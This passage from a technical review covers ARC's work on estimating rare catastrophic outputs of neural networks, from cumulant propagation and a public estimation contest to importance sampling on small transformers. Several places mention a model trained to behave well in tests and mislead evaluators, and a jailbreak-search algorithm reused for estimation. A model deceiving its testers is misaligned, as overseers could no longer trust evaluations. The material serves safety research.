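- *Accuracy*: (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
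- *Method*: G is mechanistic, which means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

ARC limits the length of π mainly because it hopes to learn π alongside θ, so a training step on π should take no longer than one on θ. It also thinks an explanation of this length is enough, because an object containing structure much larger than itself would be an outrageous coincidence.

ARC doesn't expect the advice π to explain everything. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, and it happens, for no further reason, to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 ways of setting those ten. The advice should identify the ten bits that matter, and the estimator can then run all 1,024 cases. If it can run only 512, it should count the rest as half 1s and half 0s. If the outputs are like coin flips, its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with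 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because a mechanistic estimator sometimes has only a modest advantage, ARC claims only that it can match sampling in general. ARC expects much better results on trained networks, which have far more structure.

A developer who wants to certify a very small p needs those better results, because matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough. The network outputs 0 or 1, so the variance is p(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. If p is one in a million and the budget is N = 10,000 runs, the accuracy requirement allows an error of √(10^(−6)/10^4), or 10^(−5), which is ten times p. An estimator that always returned zero would meet the requirement whenever p was below about 1/N. Even a proof of the matching sampling principle would therefore not let a developer certify probabilities too small to estimate by testing.

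ARC points out a loophole in this first version. The explanation π could simply contain the value of E[M_θ(x)], and G could copy it out without using any of the network's structure. To close the loophole, ARC splits the input into a *context* c and a remainder x, and requires G to estimate the average output for a randomly chosen context. The accuracy requirement becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

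where E_c is an average over contexts and E_x and Var_x are taken over the rest of the input. If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 different answers, far too many to write down in an explanation about as long as the network's weights.

G doesn't have to be accurate for every c. A context could contain an arbitrary computer program for the network to run, and π can't explain that program because π doesn't depend on c. The principle therefore allows large errors in rare contexts, which may be the ones a developer cares about most.

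### What counts as mechanistic

If G didn't have to be mechanistic, the principle would be almost trivial, since G could itself be sampling. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Winer, who works at ARC, gives the working rule that an estimator must never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. The rule applies to the network's parts as well as the whole. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator can't assume that they are correlated in general. ARC's example of a detector with three one-in-a-million conditions breaks this rule, because the estimate uses sampling to measure how often each condition holds. Only the multiplication of the three probabilities is mechanistic.

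The rule can lead to strange answers, as it did for the 20-bit function that gave 1 in all 100 tests. In ARC's more extreme version, an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0 and contains nothing else of use. After 100 tests that all give 1, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs. With n = 100, this is about 10^(−28). If an output of 1 means a catastrophe, the estimate of p is practically zero even though all 100 tests were catastrophic.

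ARC responds that if a network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation why, and G will return 1 once given it. Until G has that explanation, the tests are better evidence.

In Winer's own example, the same rule gives a much better answer than sampling. The task is to estimate what fraction of the numbers up to 2^30, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. We score each number +1 if that number of factors is even and −1 if it is odd, and write S for the average score. Suppose we factorise 10,000 random numbers and their scores add up to 100. Sampling gives S = 100/10,000, or 0.01. A mechanistic estimator treats +1 and −1 as equally likely and the scores of different numbers as unrelated, so it counts every unexamined number as zero. It returns 100/2^30, or about 0.0000001.

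If the scores behave like coin flips, the true S is typically about 0.00003 above or below zero, so the mechanistic estimate is about 300 times closer than the sampled one. Mathematicians have proved that the two scores are equally common in the long run. They haven't proved that the scores are unrelated, though this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. If the scores turned out to be related, Winer expects there would be an argument showing why, which someone could give to the estimator as advice.

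In both examples, the mechanistic estimator divides by the number of possible inputs instead of the number tested. This works for prime factors, where the estimator's starting presumption is right, but fails for the network, where it is wrong. The word "mechanistic" describes only how an estimate is obtained, so a mechanistic estimate isn't necessarily accurate or cautious.

Winer's example also shows that a mechanistic estimator may use randomness. ARC's earlier rule of thumb was that mechanistic estimators avoid random sampling, but Winer allows them to choose at random which cases to examine, as long as they assume nothing about the cases they don't examine.

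The rule is this strict because training may have shaped a model to look good in tests, and perhaps to mislead the people running them. Winer wants to break the model into simple pieces that can't work together to produce misleading results. He relaxes the rule for facts about the outside world, such as how often people ask for help with homework. Nobody can deduce these frequencies from a network's structure, but they haven't been shaped to mislead anyone, so he is willing to learn them from data.

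### Finding the explanation

A developer can only use an explanation they can find. Gowers suggests that greater coincidences are, at least on average, easier to explain, which is encouraging if trained networks are as surprising as ARC thinks. But he also observes that being able to recognise your telephone doesn't make it easy to find, and a short explanation could likewise be easy to use but practically impossible to discover.

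ARC therefore has a *train and explain* version of the principle. A training algorithm T takes a string of random bits s, which determines the starting weights and the choice of training data, and produces final weights T(s). For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that reads the same s and produces an explanation E(s), in at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. E can follow the training step by step and record structure as it forms. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining together take twice as long as training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

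Winer thinks monitoring the training process is necessary for estimates that stay reliable under adversarial pressure, partly because cryptographers believe a finished program can be disguised so that its code reveals only what it does. A laboratory that only fine-tunes an existing model would have no record of how most of the model's structure arose, and might have to train a new one from scratch.

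Nobody yet knows what form the explanations should take. One idea is that any structure in a network that would mislead an estimator should also allow a shorter description of the network's weights. ARC suggests first finding an estimator that needs no explanation when the weights can't be compressed. When they can, the explanation would be the compressed version, and the estimator would work on that instead.

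Winer applies this idea to AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines all its weights, but running that program means repeating all the training. Progressively longer programs might produce the same weights progressively faster, so perhaps the advice should be a series of such programs. He calls much of this thinking half-baked. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example, and he says continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.

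### Trusting the explanation

The matching sampling principle does not require G to be able to check that π is true. In ARC's example, T tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is, purely by chance, much higher than its structure would suggest. E can observe this search and record that the weights are unlucky. Luck has no structural explanation, so E can't give a short justification, and G has to accept the claim without checking it.

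A version with checkable advice would need to give G more time, by a factor equal to the length of θ. For a model with a billion weights, each estimate would take at least a billion times as long. ARC doubts that this would be feasible and considers it unnecessary, because train and explain already limits the average error. But a regulator or customer who didn't observe the training couldn't tell whether an explanation was false without repeating the work.

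The limit on the average error is also weaker than it sounds. The original principle applies to every choice of weights, but it doesn't help anyone find π. Train and explain addresses this, but it only requires accuracy on average over training runs as well as contexts. Suppose that 999 training runs in 1,000 produce a model with a harm probability of 0.1%, and the remaining one produces a model with 1%. An estimator that always returned 0.1% would have a mean squared error of about 8 × 10^(−8). With a budget of 10,000 model runs, the principle allows about 10^(−7), so this estimator qualifies even though it understates the bad model's harm probability by a factor of ten. If the developer ran the bad model 10,000 times, she would see about 100 failures instead of the 10 she expected, and would know that something was wrong.

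A proof of the train and explain version for a particular architecture and training algorithm would still give her a probabilistic bound. If the mean squared error is at most 10^(−7), no more than 5% of training runs can have a squared error above 20 times that, so p is at most 0.14 percentage points above the estimate in at least 95% of runs. As with a confidence bound, she can't tell whether her model is one of the exceptions. The rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.03% from 10,000 clean tests, so this bound would be useful only if the estimator were far more accurate than sampling.

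### Facts with no reason inside the network

Some of what a network does has no explanation in its structure. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world that its training data recorded. The researcher who left ARC in 2025 calls such facts *empirical regularities*, and they are his greatest worry about ARC's plans. An explanation has to accept some of them as given. But an explanation that also accepts the model's good behaviour in tests as given is useless for safety, because a deceptive model would behave well in tests too.

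He knows of no way to draw the line. ARC's plan is to score explanations automatically, so that a search with a limited budget covers what matters most. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better. But a search that rewards such discoveries could use its whole budget on physics that the model hasn't learned, and never reach the part of the network that produces deception. Restricting the search to what the model has learned might avoid this, but he doubts that the restriction has a clear meaning. The problem is worse for a model that answers questions by running code or searching the internet, because its success depends on things that are not in its weights.

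Hilton at first defended the more limited goal of a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works on neural networks. He later agreed that no realistic use in alignment can avoid empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He and his colleagues could think of only one exception, estimating the probability of a mathematically defined catastrophe on a mathematically defined input distribution, and they didn't find it especially compelling. He doesn't think empirical regularities are a bigger obstacle than formalising heuristic explanations. He expects the problem of empirical regularities to become more concrete once such explanations exist, but he now thinks it is worth working on both problems at once.

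### The odds

Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, describes its plan as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives a less than 50% chance, is that finding the explanation for an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself, which for a neural network means training the network.

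He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, even when the models have learned from real-world data, and using those explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. The researcher who left puts the chance at roughly zero, though he admits this may sound overconfident. He recalls that his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

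Christiano also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months. So far, ARC's clearest successes are with random networks, which have no learned structure to explain.

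## Estimating a network's average output from its weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use cumulant propagation to estimate the average outputs of wide, shallow random networks, and in some cases they beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who proposed deduction-projection estimators.)

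The networks are *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), which alternate weight matrices with an activation function, usually ReLU. A network of width n has n inputs, n outputs and n neurons in each of its L hidden layers. Its weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and its inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs from the weights of one particular network. Theorists of wide networks usually fix the input and average over random weights instead.

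Wu and colleagues also test networks whose last step returns only 1 or 0, so that the average output is a probability, like p.

### Cumulants

*Cumulants* describe a distribution order by order. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is whatever is left of E[XYZ] after subtracting the part that means and covariances account for:

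κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]Cov(Y, Z) − E[Y]Cov(X, Z) − E[Z]Cov(X, Y) − E[X]E[Y]E[Z].

Higher-order cumulants follow the same pattern. A Gaussian's cumulants are all zero from the third order up, so cumulants of these orders measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

For example, let X and Y be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. All three means and all pairwise covariances are zero, yet XYZ always equals 1. The relationship only shows up in the third-order cumulant, which is 1. An estimator that used only means and covariances would estimate the average of XYZ as 0.

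Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K and, with one exception described below, treats the rest as zero. A larger K captures more relationships but requires much more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, about 2.8 million third-order cumulants and about 183 million fourth-order ones.

### From one layer to the next

The calculation begins with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and all other cumulants equal to 0. It then goes through the network one operation at a time.

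Multiplying by a weight matrix W turns each new number into a weighted sum of the old ones. The cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from those of its terms, so this step adds no error. The means and covariances change as they do in covariance propagation, which is the case K = 2. The third-order cumulant of the new neurons a, b and c is the sum, over all old neurons i, j and k, of

W_ai · W_bj · W_ck · κ(X_i, X_j, X_k).

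The activation function is harder, because the average of ReLU(z) depends on the whole distribution of z. Wu and colleagues therefore rewrite the function as a *Hermite expansion*, a sum of polynomials chosen to suit the bell curve. The first four polynomials are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. If z is a standard Gaussian, any two of them are uncorrelated, and all except the first average zero. For ReLU the expansion begins

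ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

The mean after the ReLU is the first coefficient, 0.399. Now take two standard Gaussians with correlation r. Each polynomial in one is correlated only with the same polynomial in the other, and working out those correlations gives a covariance after the ReLU of

0.25r + 0.08r² + smaller terms in r⁴ and above.

Setting r = 1 in the same series gives the variance of a single ReLU output, which is 0.341. The first two terms alone add up to 0.33.

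A neuron's activation is generally not a standard Gaussian, so the algorithm makes a separate expansion for each neuron from its estimated mean and variance. It then adds terms for any third- and higher-order cumulants it tracks. The means it tracks after the last layer are its estimates of the network's average outputs.

This works well in wide networks because each weight matrix mixes many activations, which pulls the distribution back towards a Gaussian. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and is zero for a Gaussian. The output of a ReLU on a standard Gaussian has a skewness of 1.6, but a random weighted sum of 256 independent outputs like this typically has a skewness of only about 0.025. In the earlier example where a Gaussian description overstated the mean by 21%, there was no weight matrix between the two ReLUs.

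Low-order versions of the method already existed. In 1999, Frey and Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance after a ReLU, and several groups have since worked on covariance propagation. Wu and colleagues extend the method to any order and analyse how the error depends on width.

### Two corrections

An algorithm can't keep every term of the Hermite expansion, and dropping terms causes the largest errors when a neuron is paired with itself. In a layer of width 256, two different neurons typically have a correlation of around 1/√256, or about 0.06. Keeping only the term 0.25r then makes their estimated covariance 2% too small, and this error shrinks as the network gets wider. But a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so keeping only that term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, which is 27% too low at any width. This is like treating the two inputs to "x AND x"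 as independent.

The first correction is to expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself, and to use these expansions for cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. Wu and colleagues call the results *power cumulants*. For K = 2, this means calculating each variance exactly from the average of ReLU(z)² and using the shortcut only for pairs of different neurons.

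The second correction, for odd K, is to track one extra number of order K + 1, which is the exception mentioned above. For K = 1 this number is the sum of all the neurons' variances. It is needed because an activation with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has a mean of 0.399σ after a ReLU, which an algorithm that tracked only means could not calculate. For K = 3 the extra number is a sum of fourth-order cumulants in which the neurons occur in pairs.

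An ablation on networks with four hidden layers showed that the algorithm needs these corrections. The full algorithm's mean squared error fell roughly as 1/n^K once n was large. Without the corrections, widening the network no longer reduced the error, and the algorithm could not compete with sampling.

### What the theorems cover

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about MLPs with random Gaussian weights, a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions, as the width n grows. Both concern the squared error on each output, averaged over the random weights. The target for this error is ε², which may shrink with n but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of".

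Theorem 5.1 states that an algorithm can achieve an average squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²). Sampling takes the same time up to a constant factor, because it needs about 1/ε² runs and each run takes about n² operations per layer. The theorem therefore roughly establishes the matching sampling principle for these networks.

The algorithm in Theorem 5.2 reduces the time to O(n/ε²), a factor of n less than sampling, provided that ε² is O(1/n²). Sampling needs about n² runs to reach ε² = 1/n². The algorithm saves time by storing the highest-order cumulants in a *factorised* form, which doesn't change the estimate. For K = 3, it keeps tables of about n² numbers instead of n³.

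ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems don't strictly cover the networks in most of the experiments, though Wu and colleagues believe the proofs can be extended. More seriously for a developer, the theorems bound the average error over random networks rather than the error for any particular network, so the error for her network could be much worse than average. The constant in O(ε²) is also unspecified, so she can't even calculate a bound that holds for 95% of networks, as she could with train and explain.

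The method is also less accurate in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly agree. If so, doubling the number of layers multiplies the order-3 algorithm's relative squared error by about eight, while sampling's stays the same.

### Tests on random ReLU networks

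The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, with five random sets of weights for each shape. To find the true averages, the team ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. They measured compute by counting arithmetic operations.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as much computation as the factorised algorithms to be equally accurate. With four hidden layers, it would have needed 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, the factorised algorithms became worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, tracking more orders could increase the error. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

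Operation counts understate the current code's running time, because most of that time is spent on steps that add little to the count. Wu and colleagues expect that better programming would fix this.

Researchers tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU in networks with four hidden layers with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that a particular number in the network exceeds 3. They used the order-3 algorithm, which took about as much computation as N = 5,695 runs of the network. Its typical error was under 30% of the true probability even for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about one in 570,000. It remained better than every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

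For comparison, if a developer ran a network 5,695 times and saw no failures, the rule of three would only show that p is below about one in 1,900. So the algorithm gives her what she wants from white-box access, a way to distinguish between probabilities that look the same in testing. The 30%, though, is a typical error over many random networks.

The test is also favourable because nothing in a random network singles out a particular rare event. Numbers deep inside a wide random network are close to Gaussian, and the chance of exceeding 3 follows fairly smoothly from the mean, the variance and a few corrections. Training could change this. For example, a trained network could contain a number that behaves as a standard Gaussian, except that one input in a billion triggers a mechanism that adds 10 to it. This raises its mean by about 10^−8, its variance by about 10^−7 and its fourth-order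 cumulant by about 10^−5. An estimator that tracked those quantities with ordinary accuracy would treat the number as Gaussian and put the chance of exceeding 8 at less than 10^−15, when it is about 10^−9. To catch this, the estimator would need an argument that identifies the mechanism.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, started a public contest to improve on these algorithms. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledges that its methods break down as networks get deeper but says it is "very confident" that they can be significantly improved.

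Contestants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of every neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd counts the program's arithmetic operations, so faster hardware doesn't help. A program's score, where lower is better, is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used. That share has a minimum, which has since been lowered to a tenth. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithm to be mechanistic.

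Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with a width of 256 and a depth of 32 layers, and set a budget large enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling" (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

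Most contestants haven't published their methods. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), written with help from a language model, surveys the methods that have been published. The strongest published entries rely on the fact that doubling the input to a ReLU network without added constants doubles its output. A contestant can therefore account for the input's length exactly and needs to average only over its direction. Several teams independently chose the same 66,048 directions, which consist of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. skye_nygaard (2026) used an arrangement of this kind to score 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

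*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a sampling entry and a mechanistic one. For the sampling entry, the team ran the network on the 66,048 directions, compared the average activations at layer 9 with an analytic estimate, and used the difference to correct the final averages. This correction reduced the error by about 18%, so most of the accuracy came from the choice of directions. The mechanistic entry used order-3 cumulant propagation with a compressed version of the fourth order. Its error was 77% lower than the ordinary order-3 algorithm's in the team's tests, but it still scored worse than plain sampling.

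| Phase 1 entry | Method | Public score | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi, mechanistic | Cumulant propagation | 1.65 × 10^−6 | 2.6 times worse |
| Plain sampling | Random inputs | 6.5 × 10^−7 | – |
| skye_nygaard | Chosen directions | 1.55 × 10^−7 | 4.2 times better |
| Team Puffi, sampling | Chosen directions and an analytic correction | 9.1 × 10^−8 | 7 times better |
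| ednacob, the public leader | Unpublished | 1.8 × 10^−8 | 35 times better |

These scores are from public test networks. When AIcrowd announced Phase 2, it was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks. After a final rescore, it had also removed two entries with even lower scores.

The leader's method could be important. One contestant offers a computer-checked proof that no fixed set of 66,048 positively weighted inputs can do noticeably better than the standard arrangement, measured by expected error on infinitely wide random networks. The leader's squared error, before adjusting for compute, is about five times lower than that arrangement's. jamesrahenry suspects that the leader adapts the sample to each network's weights, which would make the winning method a hybrid.

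Depth seems to explain most of the trouble that cumulant methods had in Phase 1. According to the first version of the survey *A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant found that adding third-order cumulants improved accuracy by a factor of 46 at 4 layers, but only 1.3 at 32. The same contestant found that an error in the estimated means passes from layer to layer without shrinking, so errors accumulate. In other tests, jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic estimator with plain sampling using equal compute. Sampling became more accurate at some depth below 24 layers at width 64, but not until at least 48 layers at width 1,024. The width and depth of Phase 1's networks were close to the point where the two methods are equally accurate.

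For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to help methods like cumulant propagation. The ratio of depth to width falls from 1/8 to 1/64, so Wu and colleagues' conjectured limit on the order-3 error becomes 512 times smaller. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an early hybrid that took 75% of its estimate from a form of covariance propagation and 25% from sampling, and scored 25% better than its baseline.

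Cumulant methods soon did much better. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes an order-3 method that ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September, with a score about 200 times better than plain sampling on the same networks. Wu and colleagues' order-3 algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget, and 504aldo cut this to about a quarter of the budget. 504aldo also halved the error by approximating part of the fourth-order information as a multiple of the covariances, with one multiplier per layer.

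The results are 504aldo's own, and a language model wrote the code and the research log. The multipliers come from a fit to eight public networks, and nobody has derived them. Using them assumes that new random networks resemble those eight, so the method is not fully mechanistic by ARC's rule. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* give less credit to methods that rely heavily on fine-tuned constants or sampling.

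The entries at the top of the leaderboard on that date had similar or smaller errors and used less compute, but 504aldo doesn't know how they work, so it is unclear whether a mechanistic method or a hybrid is ahead. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, and the final ranking will depend on networks that no contestant has seen.

The contest is only about average activations, so a method could win it and still be useless for bounding p. The 66,048 directions in the best Phase 1 samples give a very accurate average, but they would almost certainly miss an event that occurs on one input in a billion. Better cumulant methods might be more useful here, because they describe how activations are distributed and don't need the event to appear in a sample.

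### From random weights to trained ones

ARC hopes to extend these methods to trained networks by adapting them after each training step. This would also be useful because cumulant estimates are differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in a weight would affect them. A developer could therefore use them to train a network to lower its estimated harm probability, as in Hilton's proposal for rare triggers.

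Wu and colleagues tried a small version of this called *mechanistic distillation*. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, each with four hidden layers. At every step, they estimated the average difference between the two networks from their weights and adjusted the student to reduce it, without running either network on any inputs. The student learned well, but ordinary training on sampled inputs did slightly better with the same amount of computation. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because their estimates are reliable only for random networks, and a student stops being random as it learns.

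For trained networks, they propose splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part, which cumulants could handle as before. They expect identifying the structured part to require access to the training process, as in train and explain, and leave this to future work. Their theorems and main experiments cover only fully connected networks with random weights. They haven't applied the algorithm to a transformer or to a deep network trained on real data. In the closest earlier work they cite, from 2022, Fischer and colleagues used cumulants of the input images, mainly with covariance propagation, to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

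ARC has also developed mechanistic methods that compete with sampling at estimating the average of random products. One example is the probability that a random point lies on the correct side of every plane in a random set. Each plane contributes a factor of 1 if the point is on its correct side and 0 if it isn't, so the product is 1 only when the point is on the correct side of all the planes, and the average of the product is this probability. A catastrophe detector that requires several conditions to hold has the same form, but training could create relationships between its conditions that random planes don't have.

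Even for a trained network, the calculation would have to start from the cumulants of the input distribution. Wu and colleagues hope to use such methods where people can write that distribution down exactly, as in board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of messages people send to a language model, so developers have only samples. Wu and colleagues list such distributions among their open problems.

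## Estimating rare outputs of trained language models

Cumulant methods can estimate the probability of rare events in random networks from the weights alone, but for trained language models researchers still have to run the model. They can make the rare event more common and correct the estimate for the change, or record ordinary activations and extrapolate to values too rare to observe. Both approaches have produced useful estimates of probabilities well below one over the number of runs, but neither gives a sound upper limit on the event's probability.

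### Making the event common, then correcting for it

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a substitute distribution Q, under which the rare event happens often. Each draw x gets a weight D(x)/Q(x), which is its probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the substitute. The estimate of p is the average of C(M(x)) · D(x)/Q(x) over the draws, so a draw that doesn't produce the event counts as zero. The method relies on the identity

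E[C(M(x))] for x drawn from D = E[C(M(x)) · D(x)/Q(x)] for x drawn from Q.

The estimate is *unbiased* (its expected value is p) as long as Q gives nonzero probability to every input that could cause the event.

Suppose a model reads six random digits and produces a catastrophic output only for 777777, so p is one in a million. The developer chooses a Q in which each digit is a 7 half the time and the other nine digits share the other half equally. Now 777777 comes up once in 64 draws, and its weight is 64/1,000,000, or 0.000064. In 6,400 draws she should see it about 100 times, which gives an estimate of

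100 × 0.000064 / 6,400 = 10^−6.

The typical error is about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need around 100 million runs to do as well.

But suppose the model also misbehaves whenever the first five digits are all 3s, which she hasn't noticed. This raises p to 11 in a million. Under Q, each digit has a 1 in 18 chance of being a 3, so the chance that the first five all are is about one in 1.9 million, and 6,400 draws have a 0.3% chance of including such a case. The other 99.7% of the time, she again gets an estimate of about one in a million, 11 times too low. She can't tell this from her data, because she still sees about 100 hits and the usual calculation still gives an error of 10%. The estimate remains unbiased only because the rare samples that include the five 3s give an average estimate of about 0.3%, more than 250 times too high.

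### Four methods on small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with extrapolation on a task small enough to find the right answers by brute force. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, for how likely it is to come next. In this task, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, and the aim is to estimate how often the output is a particular target token.

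The models are transformers with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, trained on web text and Python code. The inputs come from eight artificial distributions, including hexadecimal strings, random English words, random Spanish tokens, Python tokens that end in a colon, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Tokens within each distribution are independent, so D(x) is a product of token probabilities. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and then tried them on the other four, with similar results.

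To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens that the model produced between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each method was limited to 2^16 (65,536) model runs, in which plain sampling would usually not produce the target. For the rarest targets, even the estimates from 2^32 runs are rough, since a one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times.

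*Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* changes how likely each token is at each position of the input. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit, on average. If D_i(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, and s_i(x) is that average effect, the new probability is proportional to

D_i(x) · exp(s_i(x)/T),

where the constant T controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. The average effects depend on which inputs the method draws, so it works in rounds. It starts from the original distribution, draws a batch, measures the effects, updates the probabilities and draws again. The final answer averages the importance-sampling estimates from all the batches. Because this method treats each position separately, it can miss combinations. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, for example,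 no single token looks especially helpful.

*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* handles combinations by scoring whole inputs. It aims to draw each input with probability proportional to D(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t(x) is the target's logit. Sampling from this distribution directly is impractical, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in those proportions in the long run. It discards the early part of the walk and reweights the rest. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks. They note that any red-teaming method can be turned into importance sampling if one can calculate the ratios.

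The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to activations or logits from ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. *Gaussian Logit Difference*, a simple baseline, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input, treats that gap as roughly Gaussian, and estimates how often it would reach zero.

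*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* uses the vector of activations that the model converts into logits in its last step. It first *whitens* these vectors, rescaling and rotating them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then finds the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target, and splits each whitened activation vector into a part a that lies along this shortest vector and a remainder b. It assumes that a and b are independent, combines every a with every b, and returns the share of combinations that produce the target. This gives n² combinations from n runs, and sorting the values of a lets the method count the successful ones without checking each one.

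Suppose the target appears only when a and b are both unusually large, and each is that large on one input in 1,000. Among 65,536 inputs, a and b are each large on about 66. If a and b are independent, there is only about a 6% chance that any input has both. But combining every a with every b gives about 4,300 successes out of 4.3 billion pairs, or one in a million, which is the right answer. However, whitening only removes correlation, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. If one input in 100,000 makes both a and b large, p is at least 10^−5, but the estimate is still about 10^−6.

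Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. Both importance-sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than the Gaussian baseline. The baseline barely improved on the best constant guess, which stood in for plain sampling. The independent-token method was better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Results also varied between distributions; for example, the random walk did well on hexadecimal strings and the independent-token method on Spanish. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced sampling methods might have done better than either.

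ARC remains more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling can't produce a positive estimate until it finds an input that causes the event. If the trigger depends on a cryptographic hash, no search would find such an input. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Extrapolation doesn't correspond to any red-teaming method, so training against its estimates could offer a new way to reduce the probability of rare failures.

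### Zeros, and a second test

In the rarest cases, the importance-sampling methods often returned exactly zero, which would make the score infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every estimate before scoring it, by raising it to a power, multiplying it by one constant and adding another. For each method and input distribution, they chose the three numbers that gave the best score on the tokens other than the one being scored. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that a developer couldn't do this, because choosing the numbers requires the true probabilities.

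Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions without the adjustment, using a new score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Users can choose how much more heavily the score penalizes underestimates than overestimates. They confirmed that importance sampling estimates often collapse to zero for the rarest targets. Quadratic Logit Decomposition never had this problem, but its estimates tended to be too high, especially for these targets.

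They also introduced an extrapolation method based on *splitting*, which replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. Webb and colleagues had already used splitting on image classifiers, where they searched among inputs. Parulekar and Liu search among activations instead:

1. They whiten the model's final activations and fit a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails to each coordinate.
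2. They draw a population of points from the fitted distribution and score each by how far the target's logit is above the best of the others. At first, nearly all of these scores are negative.
3. They set a threshold within the current range of scores, discard the points below it, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
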